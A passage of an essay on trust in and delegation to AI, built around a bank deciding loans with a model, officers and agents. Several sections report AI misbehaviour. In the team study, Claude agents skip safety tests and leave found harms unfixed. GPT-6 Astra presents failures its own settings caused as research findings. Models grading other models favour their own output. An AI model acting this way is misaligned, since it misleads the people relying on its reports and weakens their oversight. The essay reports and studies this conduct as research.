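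A board could arrive at a different lending policy under each of these three theories. A utilitarian board might accept some wrongful refusals if the policy did more good than harm. A duty-based board might ask whether its own members would accept a refusal that nobody could explain to them. An Aristotelian board might refuse a man who wants money for gambling, even if he would certainly repay it. Wu and colleagues suggest that combining all three theories may work best, but they give no way to settle conflicts between the theories.

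They also list more than twenty paradoxes. Many are ordinary tensions, such as between short-term and long-term goals, but two can mislead anyone deciding whether to trust a model. The first is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup of the data reverses when the subgroups are combined. Suppose the bank checks its model's approvals for bias and gets these figures.

| | Women approved | Men approved |
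|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 90 of 100 (90%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Business loans | 160 of 400 (40%) | 35 of 100 (35%) |
| All loans | 250 of 500 (50%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |

The model approves women more often than men for each kind of loan, but much less often overall, because most of the women applied for the loans that are harder to get. If the applicants freely chose what to apply for, the separate figures are probably the better guide. If the bank's own staff steer women towards business loans, the total shows something that the separate figures don't. The bank needs to know how the applications came about to decide which figures to rely on. Wu and colleagues cite a method that uses decision trees to flag possible cases automatically, along with other researchers' warning that nothing removes the problem altogether.

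The second trap is the accuracy paradox, as with the useless model that is 95% accurate because it predicts repayment for everybody. Wu and colleagues recommend looking at precision, or positive predictive value, which at the bank is the share of people flagged as likely defaulters who really do default. The formula is

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives).

Their footnote gives the wrong formula for precision, with true negatives where the false positives should be. They define the two related measures, sensitivity and specificity, correctly, so this is probably a slip, but it could lead the bank to choose a worse model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default. One model flags 100 people, 30 of whom default. Its precision is 30%, but the footnote's formula gives 30 / (30 + 880), or 3.3%. A second model flags 500 people, including the same 30 defaulters. Its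 precision is 6%, but the footnote's formula gives 30 / (30 + 480), or 5.9%. A bank that used the footnote's formula would prefer the second model, which wrongly flags 470 good borrowers instead of 70.

### What the taxonomy leaves undecided

Suppose the board works down through the levels. Its objective is to lend to more people with little credit history without raising losses. It wants articulate trust because it will have to give reasons for refusals, so it picks explainability, fairness and generalizability. Generalizability matters most for the nurse, because a model that learned from other people's loans may not work for someone like her. Under generalizability, the survey covers external validation, which means testing a model on data from somewhere else. The bank could ask a lender with many customers who have worked abroad to run such a test. The taxonomy has helped the board reach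 a sensible plan.

Another board could take the same model, pick privacy, reliability and sustainability, and conclude that the model is trustworthy. The taxonomy could not show that board to be wrong, because it has no rule for choosing or weighing dimensions. Wu and colleagues describe each class of dimensions as "just a placeholder" and let users choose any dimensions for any domain.

The survey defines a vector for each domain, T = (D1, D2, ..., Dn), in which each D is one of the chosen dimensions. The vector is intended for future computation, and the survey doesn't calculate one. Even with calculated scores, the bank would need weights or minimum scores to choose between a model that scores 0.9 on fairness and 0.6 on explainability and another that scores 0.7 and 0.8.

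The domains are also unstable, because the taxonomy sorts properties of a system by kinds of trust that, in Flores and Solomon's essay, describe how a person trusts. The same property can belong to any of them. With reproducibility, for example, a bank may take it for granted that the same file always gets the same score, which is basic trust. After two identical files get different scores, the bank may require reproducibility in its next contract, and its trust is then articulate.

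Wu and colleagues could point out that fixed weights would be wrong for most uses, since a hospital and a bank need different things. But users then need a good way to choose their own weights, and this choice is a large part of the meta-decision that the survey set out to explain.

The taxonomy still has some value because it makes people state what they want from a system before they measure anything, and it connects that purpose to particular tools. A board could use it to find a goal that no tool serves, or a fairness tool that its data team runs for no stated purpose. It also separates two responses to a result that looks wrong. If the model keeps refusing applicants with little credit history, the bank can look for better data about them, or it can reconsider whether it wants to lend to them on the usual terms.

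### A trial on credit default swaps

In a follow-up in *Trustworthy AI*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested a related scheme on an investment problem. A credit default swap is a form of insurance against a company failing to pay its debts. The buyer pays a regular premium, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. The spread rises when investors think a default is more likely, so an investor who could predict spreads would have a better idea of when to buy and sell.

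The follow-up expresses trustworthiness as a condition:

E, D, A, M ⊨ P

E is the environment, or the context of the decision. D is the data, A is the algorithm that searches for the best rules, M is the space of possible models it searches, and P is the list of properties. The symbol ⊨ comes from logic and here means "satisfies". Wu and colleagues adapted the condition from a 2021 article by the computer scientist Jeannette Wing. In program verification, a statement of this kind requires a proof that a program has a property in every situation its environment allows.

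One merit of the condition is that it applies to a whole combination, not just to a model. The bank's trees might satisfy it for car loans but not for business loans, or in one country but not in another. The weak point is P. The follow-up has twelve properties where the survey had ten dimensions, adding accuracy and usability among others and dropping sustainability. Most of the twelve are not defined exactly enough for anybody to prove that a system satisfies them, so in practice the condition works more as a checklist.

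The data had 37,526 observations and 117 usable features for 19 technology companies from 2006 to 2017. The features included a company's equity and how quickly it sells its inventory. Wu and colleagues compared boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, with three transformers, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. They measured accuracy with root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight.

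| Model | RMSE | Search for the best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 26.30 | 243 combinations |
| PatchTST (transformer) | 38.29 | None |
| TimesNet (transformer) | 54.71 | None |
| Crossformer (transformer) | 64.30 | None |

The table is weak evidence that the trees are better than the transformers, because Wu and colleagues tuned only the trees. In early runs with a similar tree method, changing the settings cut the error from 112.5 to 29.5, a much larger difference than the tuned trees' apparent lead of 12 over an untuned transformer. The tests also differed. The trees were trained on 70% of the observations for all the companies together and tested on the other 30%, while the transformers worked on one company at a time in a long-term forecasting task. Wu and colleagues call the trees the compelling choice, but they acknowledge that the transformer results are not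 optimal, which they attribute to limited time and resources.

They then used five techniques to explain the trees' predictions. The five most influential features stayed fairly stable across models, but the order of the rest could change. One technique shows how the prediction changes when a single feature varies and the others stay fixed. It assumes that the features are independent, which the figures in a company's accounts seldom are. The follow-up did not test privacy, security or data governance. Wu and colleagues also warn that the model's predictions may be less accurate because data cleaning removed many records with missing values.

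An investor would need more than the model's RMSE to decide whether to trust it. The follow-up multiplies spreads by 10,000, so an error of 26.30 is about a quarter of a percentage point, or $26,300 a year on $10 million of insured debt. Whether that is small depends on the trade. If the market spread is 150 and the model predicts 160, the difference is well within the model's usual error, so an investor should probably do nothing. A prediction of 300 would be worth looking into. The follow-up doesn't work out how large a difference would justify a trade, though the meta-decision depends on it. Since RMSE is an average, it also doesn't show whether the model did much worse during the 2008 financial crisis, when an investor would have needed it most.

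No investor took part in the experiment, and nobody stood to lose anything. Jacovi and Miller point out that measuring a model's accuracy can provide evidence that it is trustworthy but doesn't measure anyone's trust, because trust requires risk. The experiment is an example of the property view, applied to a few properties.

### Matching trust to capability

The view has a stronger form that doesn't depend on the taxonomy. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people use automatic systems such as autopilots and industrial controllers. They begin with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could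 have helped them. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, which matches what the system can do, and "not greater trust".

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a system lead to an attitude of trust. Trust helps to form an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. For example, an officer may trust the model but have no time to consult it. Lee and See place the choice in the intention, while Flores and Solomon place it in the trust itself. Lee and See's view avoids the objection that nobody can decide what to believe.

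They describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. Calibration is whether the level of trust fits the capability. (The calibration of the bank's model is different and concerns its probabilities.) Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. If the bank replaces a poor model with an excellent one and the officers trust it only slightly more, their resolution is low. Specificity is whether trust varies with the function and the moment. An officer with high specificity trusts the model on salaried applicants but not on people who have returned from abroad, and trusts it less in the first months of a recession.

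To get the match right, people need three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (what the system has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. The bank's officers might know that the model has an excellent record but not that the vendor designed it for car loans to people with long credit histories. Their trust could collapse after a few bad business loans, even though the model still worked well for those car loans.

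A less capable system can therefore sometimes be the better choice. Suppose the five hundred trees are right about 90% of applicants and a simple scorecard about 87%. If the officers understand the scorecard well enough to catch half its mistakes, without overruling it when it is right, together they are right 93.5% of the time. If the officers can't catch any of the trees' mistakes, their decisions with the trees are right only 90% of the time. These figures are invented, and real officers will also overrule some correct scores. Lee and See present this trade-off as a question for research and do not claim that simpler systems usually win.

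They also raise the problem of "meta trust", a person's trust that other people's trust in a system is appropriate. The board is in a similar position. The directors will probably never look at the nurse's score themselves, and when they leave decisions with the officers, they are betting that the officers know when to trust the model.

### Trust with the right cause

Trust can match a model's capability by accident. An officer might trust an excellent model to the right degree because its interface looks professional. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that appropriate trust need not be warranted. The officer's trust is unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense, because the model's quality did not cause it. This does no harm while the model stays excellent, but the officer will keep trusting the model if it gets worse.

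*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) divides both trust and distrust into warranted and unwarranted kinds, and concludes that people should avoid the unwarranted ones. At the bank, warranted distrust lets an officer discount the model's scores for applicants with little credit history, who are rare in its data, and still use it for everyone else. Jacovi and Miller think such distrust is what makes imperfect systems useful at all, since a system that fulfills every relevant contract may be too hard to build.

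They also describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding how a model reasons and finding that this fits one's own idea of good reasoning. An officer can get this from a short scorecard, but only with enough knowledge of lending to recognise good reasoning. Extrinsic trust comes from evidence of how the model behaves, such as test results, its record in use or the opinion of an expert who has examined it. Most users of a complex model will have to depend on extrinsic trust.

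Extrinsic trust depends on the quality of the tests behind it. According to Jacovi and Miller, the test data must be correct and represent the cases to come, those cases must not drift far from the data over time, and the measure must capture the contract in question. The test data probably don't represent the nurse's case. If the bank tested its model on 10,000 past borrowers and only a dozen had recently returned from abroad, an excellent overall result is hardly evidence about her. The officer's trust in the model could be warranted for most of that week's applicants but not for her.

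Their test of warrant is hard to run outside a simulation, because a bank could hardly make its model deliberately worse for real applicants. They also leave out trust in a system's developers, which they treat as trust between people. But an applicant never sees the model and may be trusting only the bank.

### Whether trust has to come first

Wu and colleagues hold that trustworthiness is impossible without trust. Jacovi and Miller disagree, calling the two "entirely disentangled". Taken literally, Wu and colleagues' claim is wrong, since a sound model would not become less accurate if everyone stopped trusting it.

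The claim makes more sense when applied to people. A new employee can't show that she deserves responsibility if her manager never gives her any, and being trusted may make her more careful. A model does not try harder because an officer believes in it. The vendor might try harder if a bank's trust brings a long contract and a reason to keep the model up to date, but this concerns the vendor's trustworthiness, not the model's.

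People can use a system without trusting it, which is a reason to doubt the weaker claim that they need to trust it before they can find out whether it is trustworthy. Some evidence does come only from use, and Jacovi and Miller rate data from real use as the most representative kind, as long as conditions don't change. But a bank could let a model score every applicant for a year while its officers decide without seeing the scores, and then compare the scores with how the loans turned out. This still wouldn't show whether the applicants the officers refused would have repaid. To learn that, the bank would have to lend small amounts, at its own risk, to some applicants it would normally turn down.

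## The view that AI should decide where it decides better

On the third view, a bank should decide whether its model or its officers approve loans largely by comparing their error rates. It could measure both rates by scoring every applicant with the model for a year without using the scores, and by lending to some people it would normally refuse. It should then estimate the average cost of each arrangement, including both the mistakes and the effort of avoiding them, and choose the cheapest.

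Supporters have a moral argument as well as an economic one. A wrong refusal harms the nurse equally whether a person or a program makes it. If the model would make fewer such mistakes, keeping the officers in charge means some people are refused loans they would have repaid. The real alternative to the model is the officers the bank has, though critics of automation often compare it with an ideal officer. By the same argument, officers should decide where they do better.

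Suppose a wrong decision costs 100 and an officer's review costs 5, in any unit. Of every 1,000 applicants, 700 have ordinary files, and the model gets 4% of those wrong. The other 300 have unusual files, like the nurse's, and it gets 20% of those wrong. Officers get 6% of all applicants wrong. On its own, the model makes 88 mistakes (28 on the ordinary files and 60 on the unusual ones), which cost 8,800. The officers make 60 mistakes, which cost 6,000, and their time costs another 5,000, for a total of 11,000. The bank therefore saves 2,200 by letting the model decide every application, even though the model makes more mistakes than the officers.

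That result depends heavily on the figure of 100. If it covers only the bank's own losses, and the harm to applicants adds another 100 per mistake, the total cost is 17,600 with the model and 17,000 with the officers, so the officers should decide. A supporter of this view can count any kind of harm, but someone has to assign it a number.

### Whole tasks

Engineers have compared people and machines in this way since at least 1951, when Paul Fitts studied how to divide work according to what each does best. There are usually ways to share the work between a person and a machine. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were working on the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten levels of automation. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) begins its history of autonomy levels with their scale. At the bank, the levels would look like this.

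| Level | What the computer does with a loan application |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the officer does all the work |
| 2 | Lists every option, such as approving, refusing or offering a smaller loan |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the officer approves |
| 6 | Gives the officer a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the officer |
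| 8 | Acts, and informs the officer if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the officer only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Acts and takes no account of the officer |

The biggest change is between levels 5 and 6. If a busy officer does nothing, an application at level 5 waits, while at level 6 the model's decision takes effect.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens applied the scale separately to four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A bank could collect credit records at level 10 but choose whom to lend to at level 4. Their criteria for picking a level included the machine's reliability, the consequences of its mistakes and the effects on the people who work with it. An officer who hasn't assessed an application for two years may no longer be able to do it well, a drawback of automation that the total of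 8,800 doesn't include.

Lubars and Tan (2019) point out in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* that what people want from AI is separate from what it does well. They proposed four factors that might explain how much of a task people would delegate: their motivation to do it, its difficulty, the risk involved, and their trust in the AI. They then surveyed Americans about 100 tasks, collecting 1,000 responses. Each participant rated one task and chose among doing it without AI, leading with the AI's help, helping while the AI led, and automating it fully.

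Respondents most often chose to lead with the AI's help. No task had an average preference for full automation, though that would have required at least three of a task's five respondents to choose it. Trust correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, and respondents were less willing to delegate tasks that required social skills or creativity. Lubars and Tan also expected risk to matter, but found no statistically significant correlation.

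The survey is limited as evidence about delegation today. It dates from before chatbots were common, and respondents disagreed widely about the same task (cleaning one's house was among the most contentious). It also measured preferences, and a supporter of the third view would say that preferences don't show who decides better. The missing correlation with risk gives some support to that reply, because risk is central to any comparison of expected losses. Still, preferences sometimes belong in that comparison, because a person who enjoys writing loses something by handing it over, however good the machine's prose is.

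Official guidance also includes this kind of comparison. The playbook that accompanies NIST's framework tells organisations to determine whether a system achieves its purpose and whether its development or deployment should go ahead. It describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as a standard practice, and recommends also considering methods that are only partly automated or not automated at all. For the bank, that could mean comparing the five hundred trees with a scorecard as well as with the officers. Like the framework, the playbook lets the organisation set the standard a system must meet.

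### Single cases

If the bank can tell which cases the model is likely to get wrong, handing the model the whole task wastes that information. The oldest rule for using it comes from pattern recognition, in Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Chow considered a program that can either classify a case or reject it, leaving it to some other procedure.

Let *p* be the probability that the program's best answer is wrong, *C* the cost of an error and *R* the cost of a rejection. Answering costs *pC* on average, and rejecting costs *R*. The program should therefore reject a case when

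*pC* > *R*, or *p* > *R*/*C*.

Because the cost of each case doesn't depend on the others, choosing the lower-cost option in each case also gives the lowest total cost. With several possible answers, the best is the most probable one, so *p*, the probability of error, is 1 minus the probability of that answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the same rule in general form, which is to abstain when the expected cost of answering exceeds the cost of abstaining.

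With a review cost of 5 and an error cost of 100, the bank would send the officers every case in which the model has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how many cases the model refers to the officers at each threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 6% to 5% sends them another 40 applicants. The model had between a 5% and a 6% chance of being wrong about each one, so the bank avoids about two of the model's mistakes. If the probabilities are right, the bank can work this out before it knows how any of the loans turned out.

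Chow's rule treats the cost of rejection as fixed, but a loan officer can also make mistakes. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) uses a cost that allows for this. Deferring to an expert always costs β, and it costs a further α if the expert turns out to be wrong. If the officer's chance of error is *e*, the average cost of deferral is α*e* + β, which at the bank is 100 × 6% + 5 = 11. The model should defer when α*p* is larger than that, or

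*p* − *e* > β/α.

The model should pass a case to an officer only when the officer is more likely to be right, by a margin large enough to cover the cost of the review. At the bank, this happens when the model's chance of error is above 11%. Chow's simpler rule would also send an officer the cases between 5% and 11%, where the review costs more than it saves. The ordinary files, with an error rate of 4%, stay with the model, and the unusual ones, at 20%, go to an officer.

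| Arrangement | Mistakes | Cost of mistakes | Cost of reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide all 1,000 cases | 60 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |
| Model decides all 1,000 cases | 88 | 8,800 | 0 | 8,800 |
| Model decides 700, officers decide 300 | 46 | 4,600 | 1,500 | 6,100 |

Sharing the work between the model and the officers costs less than giving it all to either one. It also produces fewer mistakes than the officers make alone, even though neither the officers nor the model has improved at the job.

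Higher stakes lower the threshold for deferring, but never below 6%, the officer's own error rate. If a mistake costs 200 instead of 100, the model should defer when its chance of error is above 8.5%. At 1,000, the threshold is 6.5%. High stakes can justify spending more on reviews, but on this view they never justify passing a case to someone who is more likely to get it wrong. People who want to reserve some decisions for humans regardless of accuracy reject this conclusion.

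The example treats all mistakes as equally bad, which isn't true of loans. With the earlier figures, the bank earns $1,000 from a borrower who repays and loses $9,000 from one who defaults. The nurse has a 12% chance of default, so lending to her would lose an expected $1,080 from default, while refusing her gives up an expected $880 in profit. Refusing is cheaper, but it still costs the bank $880 on average compared with knowing whether she would repay. By the same measure, lending to an applicant with a 1% chance of default costs only $90. The cost is highest at the cut-off, so applicants near it, such as the nurse, are most worth a second look.

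### When the numbers are wrong

The saving from 8,800 to 6,100 depends on the model's estimates of its own errors. Suppose it is wrong about 20% of the unusual files but reports a risk of error of 8%. Since 8% is below the threshold of 11%, the model keeps all 300 cases, and the cost goes back up to 8,800. The model still ranks the cases correctly, with the unusual files as the riskier ones, but the rule uses the size of the risk as well as the order. (A bank that had ignored its officers' mistakes and set the threshold at 5% would have deferred these cases after all, by luck.)

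*Multiple Reject Thresholds* confirms that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports an advantage on remote-sensing images. At the bank, this would mean one threshold for predicted repayments and another for predicted defaults. The bank could also give unusual files their own threshold, but to set it, the bank would need to measure calibration to find out how wrong the reported 8% was.

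The officers' 6% error rate needs as much care, because it is an average over all the files. The files that are hard for the model may be hard for people too. Suppose officers are wrong about 15% of the unusual files and about 2% of the ordinary ones, which still averages 6%. Reviewing an unusual file then costs 15 + 5 = 20, the same as the model's mistakes, so deferral saves nothing. The case for sharing the work depends on officers knowing something the model doesn't, such as what two years of hospital work abroad implies about a borrower. It also assumes that officers take as much care over the cases passed to them as they did when the bank measured their error rate.

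### Training the model and the deferral rule together

So far the bank has trained its model first and added a deferral rule afterwards, which wastes some of the model's capacity. A scorecard has only a few weights, and the weight that best suits ordinary applicants may be wrong for people who have come back from abroad. If officers will handle those applicants anyway, the model should use the weight that suits everyone else. The method called learning to defer therefore trains the predictor and the deferral rule together, using records of the human expert's decisions.

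In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras and colleagues (2017) compared this method with rejection learning, in which the system ignores how good the next decision-maker is. At each rate of deferral, the system that learned to defer was more accurate. The best versions outperformed both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone. They also achieved a better balance of accuracy and fairness, because training could adapt to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses. For example, if the bank's officers were unreliable about self-employed applicants, the model could learn to decide more of those cases itself. However, the decision-makers in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show how real officers would do.

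Training in this way raises a mathematical problem. The quantity the bank cares about is the number of costly mistakes, and it jumps whenever a small change to the model flips a decision. Training algorithms need a quantity that changes smoothly, so they minimise a substitute, known as a surrogate loss. A badly chosen surrogate can lead to the wrong deferral rule even with unlimited data. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found a surrogate that avoids this. Their method treats "defer" as one more answer alongside "repay" and "default". The model divides a total of 1 among the three answers, and for each past case the loss is

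loss = −log *q*(true outcome) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log *q*(defer),

where *q* is the share that the model gives to an answer. The loss is small when the model gives a large share to what really happened and, if the expert was right, to deferring as well.

When the average loss is as low as possible, each answer's share is proportional to its probability of being right. For an unusual applicant with an 80% chance of repaying and an officer who is right 94% of the time, the ratio is 0.80 to 0.20 to 0.94. Dividing by the total of 1.94 gives about 0.41 for "repay", 0.10 for "default" and 0.48 for "defer", so the case goes to the officer. For an ordinary applicant with a 96% chance of repaying, "repay" gets 0.49, slightly more than "defer", so the model decides. This basic version ignores the cost of the review. Including it would leave more cases to the model.

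Mozannar and Sontag's guarantee holds if the family of possible models is flexible enough, but a bank limited to short scorecards doesn't have a flexible family. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) therefore addresses a further guarantee, that training should find a predictor and deferral rule with zero deferral cost if the permitted family contains such a pair. It notes that several earlier surrogates lack this guarantee even with a single expert. It also covers several experts, each with their own costs, so a bank could send a farm loan to one officer and a thin file to another.

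Other recent work relaxes assumptions about the people involved. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who change over time, for example when staff take leave or resign. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers advice that depends on which expert receives the case, and it cites a 2025 method that handles missing expert records and controls how much work each expert gets. Workload matters in the loan example because giving an unusual file to an officer saves 9 (20 − 11). If the officers have time for only 100 of the 300 files, the saving drops from 2,700 to 900, and the bank should send them the files where their advantage over the model is largest.

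The mathematics here is sound, but it requires data on whether the officer was right in each past case, which are usually missing for refused applicants. Much of the theory also represents an expert as always giving the same answer to the same file, which is less realistic for a person than for a model.

### Agents that act over many steps

A credit model makes one prediction for each applicant. An AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email and databases, could handle the whole application. It might ask the nurse for payslips, write to her former employer abroad, update her file, recalculate her score and send her the decision.

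Small risks add up over a long task. If an agent has a 2% chance of failing at each of 20 steps, and the failures are independent, it completes all 20 only about two-thirds of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). If one failure costs 100, the expected cost is about 33. A bank officer could review every step, but 20 reviews at 5 each would cost 100, as much as the failure. A single review just before the letter goes out would cost 5 and might catch most of the earlier mistakes.

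The bank therefore has to choose which steps a person should check. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest considering several features of a task, including how easily someone can verify or undo the result. Checking a sum on a payslip is quick, while judging whether an agent's research was thorough takes skilled people a long time. An officer can correct a draft letter, but can't take back a refusal that the nurse has already read. At the highest stakes, Tomašev and colleagues add, monitoring an AI may cost so much that giving the work to a person is cheaper. Any comparison between using an AI and using a person should therefore include the cost of oversight from the start.

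Several researchers have proposed autonomy levels for agents, as Sheridan and Verplank did for undersea vehicles. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) names five levels after what the user still has to do.

| Level | The user's role | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The officer directs every step |
| 2 | Collaborator | The officer and the agent share the work, and the officer can take over at any point |
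| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks the officer for expertise or preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only in risky cases, after failures or when it needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The officer can read the logs and press an emergency stop |

Deferral fits most naturally at level 4, with the officer as approver. Feng and colleagues say it is an open question how to stop users at this level from losing interest and giving meaningless approvals.

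The scales use the same terms differently. In one of the scales compared in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a level 2 AI is a consultant, used only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant and the agent is in charge. A vendor that sells the bank a "consultant-level" agent could mean either. The scales also differ on full autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, and one of its scales reserves the top level for systems that can do all tasks without oversight or control. Feng and colleagues already place The AI Scientist, a system that automates research, at level 5, which requires only that the user cannot intervene except to stop the agent. Their levels therefore describe how much freedom an agent has but give little indication of whether it decides well enough to deserve that freedom.

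An agent may also pass part of its work to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task. They warn about long chains, in which one agent instructs a second and the second instructs a third. If each agent carries out any request that breaks no explicit rule, a small misunderstanding early in the chain can cause harm further down without any agent questioning it. They want agents to recognise ambiguous requests and refer them back, which amounts to deferral within the chain.

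Another safeguard is to limit the authority that agents can pass on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) sets out several kinds of limit that access-control software can enforce. The bank could let an agent approve loans only under $5,000, or only until Friday. It could forbid the agent's helpers from delegating further, or require two of three officers to agree before the agent can access a customer's account. The limits apply to the records and systems an agent can reach, because controlling access is easier than controlling everything an agent might do.

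### Teams of agents

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that when safety conflicts with cost, a team of AI agents can do much worse than one of the same agents alone. If the bank predicts a team's performance on such a task from how well one agent does it, it may therefore expect too much.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 of them. Even if the program discharged everyone else, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient.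 The agents had to choose how much of one goal to give up for the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part. They ran most arrangements about 30 times with each of five Claude models from Anthropic. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

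In a second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task would have predicted how a team of its copies performed on the other task.

Srinivasan and colleagues propose that the cause is diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group are less likely to help in an emergency. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often and so discovered fewer of its failures. When they found one, they were less likely to fix it and more likely to treat it as somebody else's job. In a statistical analysis of the sepsis task, the average gap across the models shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers took account of whether any agent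 had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. By that measure, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

The 84% figure should be read with some caution because the behaviours were recorded by another Claude model, which knew how each run had ended when it read the transcripts, although it had to support every finding with a quotation. The analysis is also correlational, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task. Experiments that changed how the teams worked provide better evidence. Having agents review one another's code did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

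A bank could run into the same problem if it had eight agents build its credit model. One might clean the data, another choose the cut-off and a third write the refusal letters. Each could do its part well without any of them checking how the finished system treats people with little credit history. The bank's comparison therefore needs the error rate of the whole arrangement it plans to use. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so the size of the effect in other companies' models is unknown.

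### Who judges which is better

The outcome of a loan eventually shows whether the decision to lend was right. Many other tasks have no such outcome, so somebody has to judge whether the AI's work is better than a person's.

The research group Epoch AI tried to do this with its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by Epoch's standards for its employees. The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment in which it limited answer length so tightly that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch did hand over one task, making basic charts,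 after a model produced acceptable ones most of the time. The third view is supposed to work this way, with each task handed to AI once AI is good enough at it.

A second round in November tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high rank on such an index is therefore not enough to show that a model is ready to take over an organisation's work.

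An organisation could save staff time by having AI models do the grading, but the models may not be neutral. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reviews evidence that models favour their own judgements, and those of related models, even after researchers allow for real differences in quality. The cause is uncertain, since a model may simply rate a certain style highly and also write in it. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

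Self-preference is a risk in any arrangement where an AI decides when to hand work to a person. An agent that overrates its own credit reports will keep cases it should pass on, much as happened when the credit model gave 8% instead of 20%. The evidence comes from language models comparing pieces of work, so it doesn't show that a set of decision trees would have the same bias. A related model is a poor judge of whether an agent writes better credit reports than a bank's officers do. The bank would do better to have people compare the reports without knowing who wrote them, and later check which reports were right about the borrowers.

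## The view that some decisions should be reserved for people

Suppose the bank runs that blind comparison and the agent's credit reports are right about more borrowers than the officers' reports. On the third view, the board should then give the agent the work. People who hold the fourth view think the board may still have good reason to refuse, because a decision can wrong someone in ways that error rates don't measure. They disagree about what those ways are, and some of their arguments apply to loans much better than others do.

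### Wisdom and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made the classic case for this view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. The program understood nothing, yet his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. Weizenbaum was appalled, and came to think that his colleagues should have been asking what computers ought to do rather than what they could do.

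His argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is calculation, which a machine can do once someone has given it a goal and some rules. Choosing takes judgement, which he thought people acquire by living a human life among other people. Any intelligence a computer developed would be foreign to human concerns. He concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". He wanted to keep them out of roles that depend on respect and understanding between people, such as therapist and judge. He also opposed uses with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless they met a pressing need that nothing else could meet.

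The AI pioneer John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum considered the question itself obscene. His reaction shows that his argument depends little on how well a computer performs. No test result could refute it, which makes it hard to use in a dispute with anyone who doesn't already share his sense of what a judge is for.

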